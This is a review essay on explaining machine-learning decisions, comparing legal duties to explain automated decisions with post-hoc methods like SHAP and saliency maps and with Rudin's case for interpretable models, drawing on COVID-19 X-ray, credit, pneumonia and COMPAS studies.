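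In *Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function*, Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2026) examine the right to an explanation of AI used by courts in the EU, Brazil and China. They are concerned that opaque systems make it harder for litigants to contest vital evidence and legal findings.

### The gap between legal duties and explanation methods

The rules demand explanations of different things, and only some of them make truth to the model a condition.

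| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it covers | Must it be true of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Person subject to a solely automated decision | Procedure and principles applied to their data, and the result | Yes ("actually applied") |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumer, if the assessment involves automated processing | Assessment, its logic and risks, and its effects on the decision | Not stated, though courts may follow the GDPR |
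| AI Act, Article 86 | Person harmed by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | Not stated |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Applicant who is refused credit | Principal reasons for the refusal | Yes (factors actually scored) |
| SR 26-2 | The bank's own reviewers and its supervisors | Soundness and limits of the model | No enforceable standard |
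| Cures Act exemption | Clinician | Basis for the recommendation | Not stated |
| *State v. Loomis* | Sentencing judge and defendant | Warnings about the tool's limits | No explanation of the score required |

Legislators thus left it to organisations, and eventually to courts, to decide whether a method is good enough. Several research groups have tried to answer this in advance. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements from three areas of mainly European law: the fiduciary duties of company directors and others who act on someone's behalf, data protection, and product safety and liability. They found that each area requires different properties and that existing methods do not fully satisfy any of them. The methods fell short mainly in the correctness of their explanations and in lacking estimates of how confident one can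 be in them.

The second shortcoming matters as much as the first, because a lender that must describe the procedure it actually applied needs to know whether the explanation in each letter is accurate. If a method is right for most applicants but gives no warning when it is wrong, the lender cannot tell which applicants it has misinformed.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied how legal scholars reasoned about explanations produced by current methods. The scholars' attitudes ranged from scepticism to optimism, and the study could not conclude that any one of the methods complied with the GDPR. It appeared in January, a month before the CJEU's judgment in CK's case, so the scholars did not have the Court's definition. Under that judgment, a bare formula is not enough, but a statement about how varying the data would change the result may be.

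Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that most research on explanation methods concentrates on technical metrics and not on compliance with the AI Act. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to connect the two. A legal expert sorted the Act's provisions into types of explanation duty, according to who receives the explanation and whether it concerns one output or the whole system. The team then translated each duty into demands on a method's faithfulness, robustness and complexity, marked each demand as mandatory, desirable or unspecified, and ranked methods by their potential for compliance. The ranking can help a developer choose a method, but it rests on one reading of provisions that no court has yet interpreted. It also rates methods in general, while a court would examine a particular explanation.

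Górski's objection goes further, because it would apply even to a perfectly faithful method. Górski argues that technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which organisations formally comply with transparency rules but consumers get nothing they can use. The tools were built by and for developers, who want to find faults in a model. When researchers showed lawyers passages with the most influential words highlighted, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them, and a refused borrower is even less able to use a list of weights.

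Like Lipton, Górski separates how someone reaches a decision from the reasons they give for it. A judge must set out the facts and the law and connect them in an argument that others can assess. A judge who relied on an expert cannot simply report that the expert gave an opinion. Górski wants the same from a bank that relies on a credit score. The bank should set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of reasoning that the consumer and the supervisor can follow. This is consistent with European data protection guidelines, under which organisations should explain why the categories of data they use are relevant.

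The CJEU's 2025 judgment weakens part of the charge. The national rulings that Górski criticises came before it, including one in which an Amsterdam appeal court required disclosure only of average weights across all cases. The CJEU held that people are entitled to an explanation of their own result and that a formula is not enough. A bank that sends a borrower a table of raw SHAP values is therefore probably breaking the GDPR, and the fault lies more with the bank's practice and weak enforcement than with the right to an explanation.

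The comparison with judges is also limited because a lender's letter is seldom reviewed on its merits. A judge's stated reasons may differ from the thoughts that produced the decision, but the legal system tolerates this because an appeal court can test those reasons. If lenders could justify refusals without regard to how the model worked, they could defend almost any score with a plausible story about income and debt, even if the model had relied on the applicant's postcode. Both the CJEU's phrase "actually applied" and Regulation B's rule on factors actually scored forbid such justifications.

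Górski's abstract proposes adding legal justification to technical explanation rather than replacing it, and in that form the two demands are compatible. In the loan example, the lender would have to defend a policy under which high debt counts against a low-income applicant more than a high-income one. The borrower or a court could ask for that defence only after learning that the model treats the two applicants differently.

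## The case that post-hoc explanations support accountability and safe use

Defenders of post-hoc explanation argue that people with the power to make decisions that shape others' lives owe them reasons. They add that the most accurate model for such a decision is often opaque, and that for some tasks nobody knows how to build one that people can understand. A post-hoc method supplies reasons without changing the model, so it doesn't make predictions less accurate. Users, regulators and affected people can use those reasons to scrutinise decisions.

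### Why decision-makers owe reasons

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) defends the duty in detail on philosophical grounds. One example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

Vredenburgh bases the right on an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. It includes having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct to meet them, and holding decision-makers accountable for mistakes and unfairness. This interest matters most in institutions that give some people authority over others and that nobody can realistically avoid. Punishment, for example, is legitimate only if people had a chance to learn the rules and obey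 them.

An interest of this kind supports a right only if explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, without imposing too great a burden. One alternative is to give people evidence of wrongdoing without an explanation. Vredenburgh argues against this alternative with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it unless they also knew why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

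To keep the burden tolerable, Vredenburgh would let institutions keep using a complex model to make decisions and explain those decisions with simpler rules that approximately describe the model. Computer scientists can build a simpler model with explicit rules and check whether its outputs match the original's on new cases. Affected people would also get free help from experts, much as welfare claimants get help from caseworkers.

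The explanations Vredenburgh has in mind differ from the output of SHAP or a counterfactual method. Someone contesting a decision needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it, while someone trying to qualify next time needs to know the rule and what generally causes the outcome the lender cares about. A refused borrower can learn from a counterfactual that she would have got the loan if her debt had been low, but Vredenburgh would also want her to know whether clearing debts makes people more likely to repay. The lender cannot learn that by querying its model.

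The right can also count against black boxes. Vredenburgh would forbid an opaque procedure for high-stakes decisions that distribute harms or entitlements if it leaves people no opportunity to understand how to meet its rules. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement when discussing American law. On this view, a lender could therefore defend its black box only if the post-hoc explanation is accurate enough for borrowers to act on.

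Other philosophers doubt that self-advocacy can support such a general right. Cordasco and colleagues argue that useful explanations must track the truth and be independently checkable. They say these demands conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go, so a general duty to explain would make decisions worse. According to a summary by MINT Research, Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. These objections are weaker in lending than elsewhere, because statutes already require lenders to give reasons and Cordasco and colleagues accept legality as a separate ground for explanation.

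### Keeping the accurate model

Lenders want complex models because they expect them to predict better. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022) found that the more complex credit models in its study generally predicted better than simpler ones and produced smaller disparities between groups. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) reports interviews with twenty finance professionals, who treated accuracy and legal compliance as non-negotiable. They saw a system that lacked either as a liability, however transparent it was. The paper also describes post-hoc methods as standard wherever financial firms use non-linear models.

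Some of the promised gains come from better data rather than opaque models. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) quotes the Bank for International Settlements as finding that non-traditional data, such as rent and utility payments, can significantly improve predictions of default, especially for people with short credit histories. A readable model could also use this data. Rudin disputes that lenders and courts need black-box models.

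The claim that no readable alternative exists is stronger for images and language. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models where feasible, but observe that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern models, including large language models. For these, post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Rudin, a leading critic of post-hoc explanation, is one of the paper's ten authors, so she agrees with defenders of the practice on this point.

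The main methods were meant for different uses. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME for people deciding whether to rely on a model, and in their best-known demonstration it showed that an image model recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Lundberg and Lee presented SHAP as a response to the tension between accuracy and interpretability, and hoped it would also show developers how to improve their models. Wachter and colleagues wanted organisations to be able to explain a decision to the person it affects without disclosing how the model works.

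Researchers have studied empirically whether the output of these methods gives anyone a usable reason, most closely in medical imaging.

### Chest X-rays and hospital markings

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks to find out what they had learned. As in the earlier work, the images with and without COVID-19 came from different places. One American hospital supplied 112,120 X-rays without the disease, while the 408 with it came from scientific papers and websites. A network could therefore score well by recognising the source of an image and ignoring the lungs.

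The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia. DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

They then computed saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often also highlighted image corners, arrows, and laterality markers, the letters that label the body's left or right side. As a second check, the team trained another network to make healthy X-rays look infected and infected ones look healthy. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently added or removed markers.

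The highlighting was only suggestive evidence, so the team swapped the markers between an infected and a healthy patient's X-rays and recorded how the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 changed. The healthy patient's odds rose about a million-fold, and the infected patient's fell by a factor of about 280. The team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the healthy patient's odds by more, and none lowered the infected patient's odds by more.

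DeGrave and colleagues concluded that such models should be explained before clinics use them, because testing a model at a new hospital may not be enough. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, or the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at both new and original hospitals. If infected patients at both hospitals are more often men, a network that has learned to recognise men will pass the test at the new hospital without detecting disease.

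In this case, however, the outside test indicated a problem before anyone looked at a saliency map. The team had also suspected the problem because of how earlier researchers had assembled their data, according to a 2021 article from the Allen School, the team's department at the University of Washington. The maps helped by suggesting which features to test. This took a lot of work, and Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays. Janizek told the Allen School that a system might appear to behave well on a few images, and that the problems became clear only across many.

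A later comparison of COVID-19 models across hospitals, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, found similar signs. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps highlighted mainly the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, which the study counted as clinically relevant. Finer gradient maps of the same network also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, which the study says may represent shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues had interpreted a highlighted heart outline as a likely sign of differences in patient positioning, so two expert teams drew opposite conclusions from much the same region. Another heatmap cannot settle such a disagreement, but an experiment like the marker swap can.

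### Explanation tools on credit models

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford ran the largest test of explanation tools in lending (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023). They evaluated tools from seven technology companies alongside open-source methods that included SHAP and LIME. They used each one to explain the same set of models, which ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The team trained the models on Americans' credit records from 2009 to 2017.

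The tasks came from legal and supervisory duties. The tools had to find the principal reasons for refusing an applicant, identify what drove disparities between groups, and show how a model would behave as economic conditions changed. The team judged whether a tool reliably found the inputs that mattered, whether different tools found the same ones, and whether a lender or borrower could use the result.

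For each duty, some tools identified relevant information about the models. No tool did best on every task, so a lender has to test a tool on each intended task and cannot assume that one reputable product will make its refusal letters, fairness reviews and risk reports all sound.

It was harder to use this information to make a model fairer. Lenders have looked for less discriminatory models partly by finding and removing the inputs that drive a disparity, and two of the companies' responses recommended this approach. The 2022 paper reports that removing the flagged inputs significantly reduced predictive performance without significantly improving fairness. A likely reason is that the remaining inputs carried much of the same information.

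Automated searches did better. In one, the researchers trained models to maximise a weighted sum of predictive performance and equality between groups, then varied the weights to produce a range of models for the lender to choose from. This method needs no explanation of the original model. The credit study therefore supports using explanations to find out what a model relies on, but gives less support for using them to work out how to fix the model.

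### Flaws that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues knew roughly what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations also work for people who do not. They deliberately trained flawed models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every image of a child before puberty, so a model could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

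Saliency maps revealed a visible tag when the researchers examined images that contained it. On the hand X-rays, the maps resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, with similarity scores between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps of sound models, which did not use the tag, also resembled that ideal, with scores from 0.46 to 0.61, so an inspector could easily conclude that a sound model relied on the tag. The maps were poor at revealing the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

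The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw a saliency map, some saw how strongly the model relied on named concepts such as stripes, and some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible flaws. The median ratings were:

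| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who received a warning and saw named concepts rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can confirm a suspicion about a visible flaw but are ineffective for finding an unknown one. The median ratings are slightly more favorable to explanations. Even without a warning, people who saw saliency maps or named concepts gave the flawed model a median rating of 3, one point below the sound model, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. But a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from deploying the model.

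In a reply published the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) showed that the earlier study's similarity scores are hard to interpret, since heatmaps of pure noise can score almost as well as ideal ones. They replaced the human inspector with a classifier trained to tell explanations of flawed models from explanations of sound ones. On simple images of shapes, the classifier judged unseen models correctly from their heatmaps 80 percent of the time when the flaw was a small square, 83 percent for a stripe and 72 percent for noise. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

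Heatmaps therefore contain information about hidden flaws that people often cannot see. But Cardozo and colleagues trained the classifier on 70 flawed and 70 sound models for each kind of flaw, so it had many examples of the flaw it was looking for. A hospital that does not know what is wrong with its model has no such examples. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that, as of 2026, researchers still tend to design such analyses for one type of failure at a time.

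### What people who use these methods report

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and asked each about a recent project. Fifteen (44.1 percent) said the explanations had helped significantly, and another eleven (32.4 percent) found them moderately helpful. The most common goals were to understand patterns in data and to increase trust, each named by 58.8 percent, followed by debugging at 52.9 percent. Only three respondents (8.8 percent) named compliance with regulations.

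The same people were often unsure whether their explanations were correct. Eight (23.5 percent) had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it, and 44.1 percent said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Just over half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4 percent cited rigorous research behind it.

The most common check, which 44.1 percent used, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This can mislead, because a faithful explanation of a flawed model should look wrong to an expert. A radiologist who rejected every saliency map that highlighted a laterality marker would have discarded the maps that revealed the flaws in the COVID-19 networks.

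The survey is too small and self-selected to show how often explanations help. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to take part, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. They think the field should first define what an explanation is for and test whether it helps people do that task, though they do not want researchers to stop developing methods. They used a language model to analyse 617 conference papers on explainability and found that only 11 percent included a study with users.

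Some severe critics of explainable AI accept that it helps developers. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want to replace the field's research programme with one based on verifying what AI systems do, but they grant that XAI tools are useful for tasks such as debugging.

### From the developer to the applicant and the judge

An explanation can be useful to a developer even when it is unreliable. If a saliency map highlights a hospital tag, the developer can erase the tag, run the model again and see whether the output changes. If the lead is false, the developer loses some time. The developer can also examine thousands of cases, and usually wants to find the fault.

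A borrower who is refused a loan gets one letter from the lender, which has an interest in defending its decision. If the letter gives debt as the main reason, she cannot rerun the model with low debt, compare herself with other applicants, or find out whether her postcode mattered more. If the explanation is wrong, she may spend years paying off a debt that hardly affected her score.

People affected by an automated decision know the facts of their own lives better than the system's developer does. Vredenburgh describes an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. It sent false debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners publicised the method, recipients could correct mistakes without an explanation of their individual notices, because they knew what they had earned each fortnight.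 This supports telling people which facts a system used and how it used them. But the campaigners had published the actual rule, which was simple arithmetic. A post-hoc approximation of a complex model would have been harder to check against a payslip.

A judge also sees one case at a time but can order a party to provide evidence or can appoint an expert, as the court in Vienna did in CK's case. With access to the lender's model, an expert could repeat the kind of experiment that DeGrave and colleagues ran, changing only the borrower's postcode and comparing the effect with that of changing other inputs. This is easier with a loan application than with an X-ray, because the expert only has to alter one entry in a table. The defendant in *Loomis* had no such access to the model used in his case.

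The expert must also have a reason to test the postcode rather than one of a hundred other inputs. Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that an explanation of a single refusal is unlikely to provide that reason. Vredenburgh's free advocates might provide it, because they would hear from many people dealing with the same institution. An advocate who has seen fifty refusals from one lender can notice that most of the applicants live in the same district and ask the court to have the postcode tested.

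## The case for using interpretable models instead

An advocate needs a court, an expert and access to a lender's model to find out whether it relies on postcodes. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on such investigations, because lenders, hospitals and courts could usually use a model that people can read. A borrower would then see the rule that decided her case, and nobody would have to check whether a separate explanation of it was correct.

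### Why a simpler explanation is wrong somewhere

If an explanation agreed with a black-box lending model in every case, the lender could discard the model and use the explanation instead. If people can read the explanation but not the model, the two must therefore differ for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90 percent of applicants is wrong for the other 10 percent, and a borrower cannot tell from her own explanation which group she is in.

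An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. In the American crime data that Rudin has studied, age and criminal history are correlated with race. A stand-in model that uses race could therefore reproduce most predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history. An explanation based on the stand-in would falsely state that the original model predicts a defendant's arrest because he is black. Rudin would call such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

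This argument is strongest against explanations that approximate the whole model. A counterfactual is a narrower claim and can be exactly true. In the loan example, the refused applicant would have scored 0.80 with low debt. Rudin objects that the most useful counterfactual involves the change that is easiest for the borrower, but the lender does not know whether she would find it easier to save money or get a better-paid job.

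### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful inputs such as age, income or number of arrests. Her argument uses the "Rashomon set", which is every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Because any dataset is finite, many different models may fit it almost equally well. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, since very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data.

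This is a conjecture about typical data and does not prove that every Rashomon set contains a simple model. Finding one can also be hard. One approach is to search for the model f that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f\text{ misclassifies case }i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of the n past cases that the model gets wrong. The second penalizes the model's size, such as the number of rules in a list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The possible lists are too numerous to check one by one, so an algorithm called CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to eliminate most of them. On data about defendants in Florida, it found the best list in under a minute.

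Rudin also offers evidence from practice. In 2018 the credit-scoring firm FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted just as well, and one won a prize. In an earlier project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

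### A sum of readable curves

The winning credit model was additive, which means that it gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

$$g(p)=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here p is the predicted probability, β₀ is a baseline, and f_j is the curve for input x_j. The function g usually converts the probability to log odds, so that effects can be added without pushing the probability outside the range from 0 to 1. To make a prediction, one reads the height of each curve at the person's value and adds the heights to the baseline. Logistic regression, the traditional method in credit scoring, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

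In the loan example, each curve has only two points, and we can add the scores directly. The closest additive model starts from 0.65, adds 0.10 for high income or subtracts 0.10 for low income, and adds 0.20 for low debt or subtracts 0.20 for high debt.

| Applicant | Original model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| High income, high debt | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Low income, low debt | 0.80 | 0.75 |
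| Low income, high debt | 0.30 | 0.35 |

With the cutoff at 0.50, both models make the same four decisions. But for high debt, the additive model lowers every applicant's score by 0.40, while the original lowers the scores of low-income applicants more than those of high-income ones. If the lender raised its cutoff to 0.58, the additive model would refuse the high-income applicant with high debt, whom the original would approve.

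A term for the pair of inputs fixes this by subtracting 0.05 from the scores in the first and last rows and adding 0.05 to the other two, which reproduces the original exactly. People can still read a pair term because it fits on a two-way chart. Interactions among many inputs don't fit on such a chart, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data where these interactions dominate.

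The additive formula is the one LIME produces for this applicant when all variants have equal weight. As an explanation of the original model, it is off by 0.05 for every applicant. If the lender uses the formula itself to make decisions, it describes each decision exactly, but the lender would need repayment data to tell whether it predicts as well as the original model.

Even with an interpretable model, the reason a lender should put first in a refusal letter depends on whom it compares the applicant with. But anyone who has the model's formula can make each comparison themselves.

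### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known case for interpretable models comes from an American project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

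The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

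The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern, and the researchers knew how to correct it. But they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because they received more aggressive care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, because anyone could see and change the weight on asthma.

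Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten pair terms on records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model learned the asthma pattern again and also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original researchers had not noticed these two patterns, which may have the same cause. A doctor can repair such a model by deleting or redrawing a curve. Each curve averages zero across the training data, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall.

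The additive model was also the most accurate of those tested. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for a boosted model, which combines many small models. According to the AAAS abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the additive model matched the best of the 1990s neural networks on these data.

To recognise the mistake, someone still had to know that asthma is dangerous. Anyone who suspected the mistake could also have tested for it in a neural network, by comparing the predictions for the same patient with and without asthma. The additive model's advantage was that doctors could inspect all 56 of its terms, including those nobody had thought to question.

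Whether the asthma curve is a mistake depends on how the model is used. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive, but needs repair before it guides treatment. Caruana added that patterns like this one improve the model's score when it is tested on similar data, so the repair would lower that score.

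### COMPAS and three short rules

In the COMPAS dispute, outsiders tried to work out what a secret model used and reached opposite conclusions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and fitted a formula that predicted the score from race, age, criminal history and other facts. Race had a large effect in the formula, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. A rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, argued that the charge rested on faulty statistics.

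Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the model. Its published guide gave a formula in which every extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. They looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. If the guide were right, these scores would fall along a straight line. Instead, the scores formed a curve, with each year lowering the raw score by 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.032 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that.

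ProPublica's formula assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the COMPAS score. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so an error about age could look like an effect of race. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from the score and tried to predict the remainder, adding race barely helped. For one type of model, the typical error fell from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

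They could not verify this either, because they had no answers to the questions on work, education and drug use, which COMPAS might rely on as proxies for race or poverty. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the formula in the guide was only an informal description.

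Even the number of inputs is in dispute. Rudin's figure of more than 130 covers the whole questionnaire. The company, now called equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the other questions concern a defendant's needs. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the score for violent crime uses at most 26 items. The number of inputs affects how often clerical errors could change a score. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 relevant entries contain an error, compared with about 23 percent of forms with 26.

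Rudin presents a complete model that the CORELS algorithm built from the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The model's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

Equivant has criticised a different short rival, a two-question scale, arguing that researchers had probably built and tested it on the same sample, which exaggerates accuracy. It also argued that equal accuracy counts in favour of COMPAS, which reaches an AUC of 0.70, the usual standard for such tools. But Rudin and colleagues cite studies on several datasets in which interpretable models predicted reoffending as well as black-box models did, so the criticism of the two-question scale does not discredit short models in general.

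Rudin and colleagues value the three-rule list because people can criticise it, though they do not recommend sentencing anyone by it. Someone could object, for instance, that it counts being male against a young defendant. A judge can also see what the list leaves out. COMPAS does not use the current charge, so it gave the lowest risk score to a man with no record who was accused of kidnapping. A judge who did not know about the omission could have taken that score at face value.

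COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, supports the case against secrecy better than the case against complexity. Rudin thinks people could understand its formula if the company published it, so disclosure alone might have settled the dispute over the tool.

### What readability costs in accuracy

The 2018 competition and the COMPAS comparison support the claim that readable models predict as well as black boxes, but recent credit studies seem to contradict it. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network had 0.792. In every hundred pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the network would rank about six more pairs correctly than logistic regression would.

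*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The best was TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained on a large collection of tables that uses a lender's past cases as examples, without further training. Its average AUC was 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, the strongest conventional method, which combines many decision trees. In a separate experiment on six of the datasets, with a default rate of 15 percent, logistic regression fell well behind both.

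Neither study tested an additive model with curves, which is a stronger interpretable alternative than logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues tested both kinds of model on the pneumonia data and on a much larger set of hospital readmissions.

| AUC | Logistic regression | Additive model with pair terms | Best black box tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.849 |
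| Hospital readmissions (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| 20,000 loan applications (Alcarva) | 0.734 | Not tested | 0.792 |
| Six loan datasets, 15 percent default (Baesens and colleagues) | 0.716 | Not tested | 0.783 |

In predicting hospital readmissions, the additive model closed almost all of the gap between logistic regression and the best black box. It might do the same for loans, but the two credit studies cannot show whether it would. Caruana and colleagues were also testing a method that some of them had developed, and the black boxes they compared it with are now more than a decade old.

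Newer comparisons also suggest that judging interpretable models by logistic regression overstates how much performance is lost by using them. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network for tabular data and describes it as fully interpretable. It compares the network on seven datasets with XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, using a score on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358, XGBoost 0.974 and the new network 0.955. The network came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets and trailed by 0.064 on the other. It is less clear that a borrower could follow the network as easily as a set of curves.

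A lender cannot know in advance which interpretable model will do best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for tasks that sort cases into two classes, such as default and repayment. Methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing and expertise, but considers a flawed decision worse in a high-stakes setting.

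The benefit of a black box also depends on the data. Baesens and colleagues found that with only 750 loans, logistic regression scored 0.673, almost level with CatBoost at 0.677, while TabPFN-3 reached 0.700. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 did worse than the older XGBoost on both datasets of intensive-care records, scoring 0.792 against 0.819 on one of them. That comparison included no additive model or rule list, so it does not show how much predictive performance an intensive-care unit would lose today by using an interpretable model.

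In the loan study, TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers by risk better than logistic regression did, but it predicted the overall default rate less accurately. Logistic regression's predicted default rate was on average within 0.08 percentage points of the real one. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 points. A bank can correct this by recalibrating the model, but it first has to check for the error.

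Lenders may be able to use a pretrained network and still get readable curves. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that processes a dataset once and produces the curves of an additive model.

### Images and text

An additive model needs inputs that are meaningful on their own, which single pixels are not. For images, Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images, called prototypes. To identify a bird, the network might match the bird's head and throat to those of a clay-colored sparrow. It adds up the similarities to reach its answer. Rudin reported in 2018 that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes researchers had derived them from.

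The network computes its answer from these matches, so they are not an approximation made afterward. If a COVID-19 network of this kind relied on laterality markers, a marker should appear among its prototypes. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a radiologist can see which two patches it matched and still not know which features made them similar.

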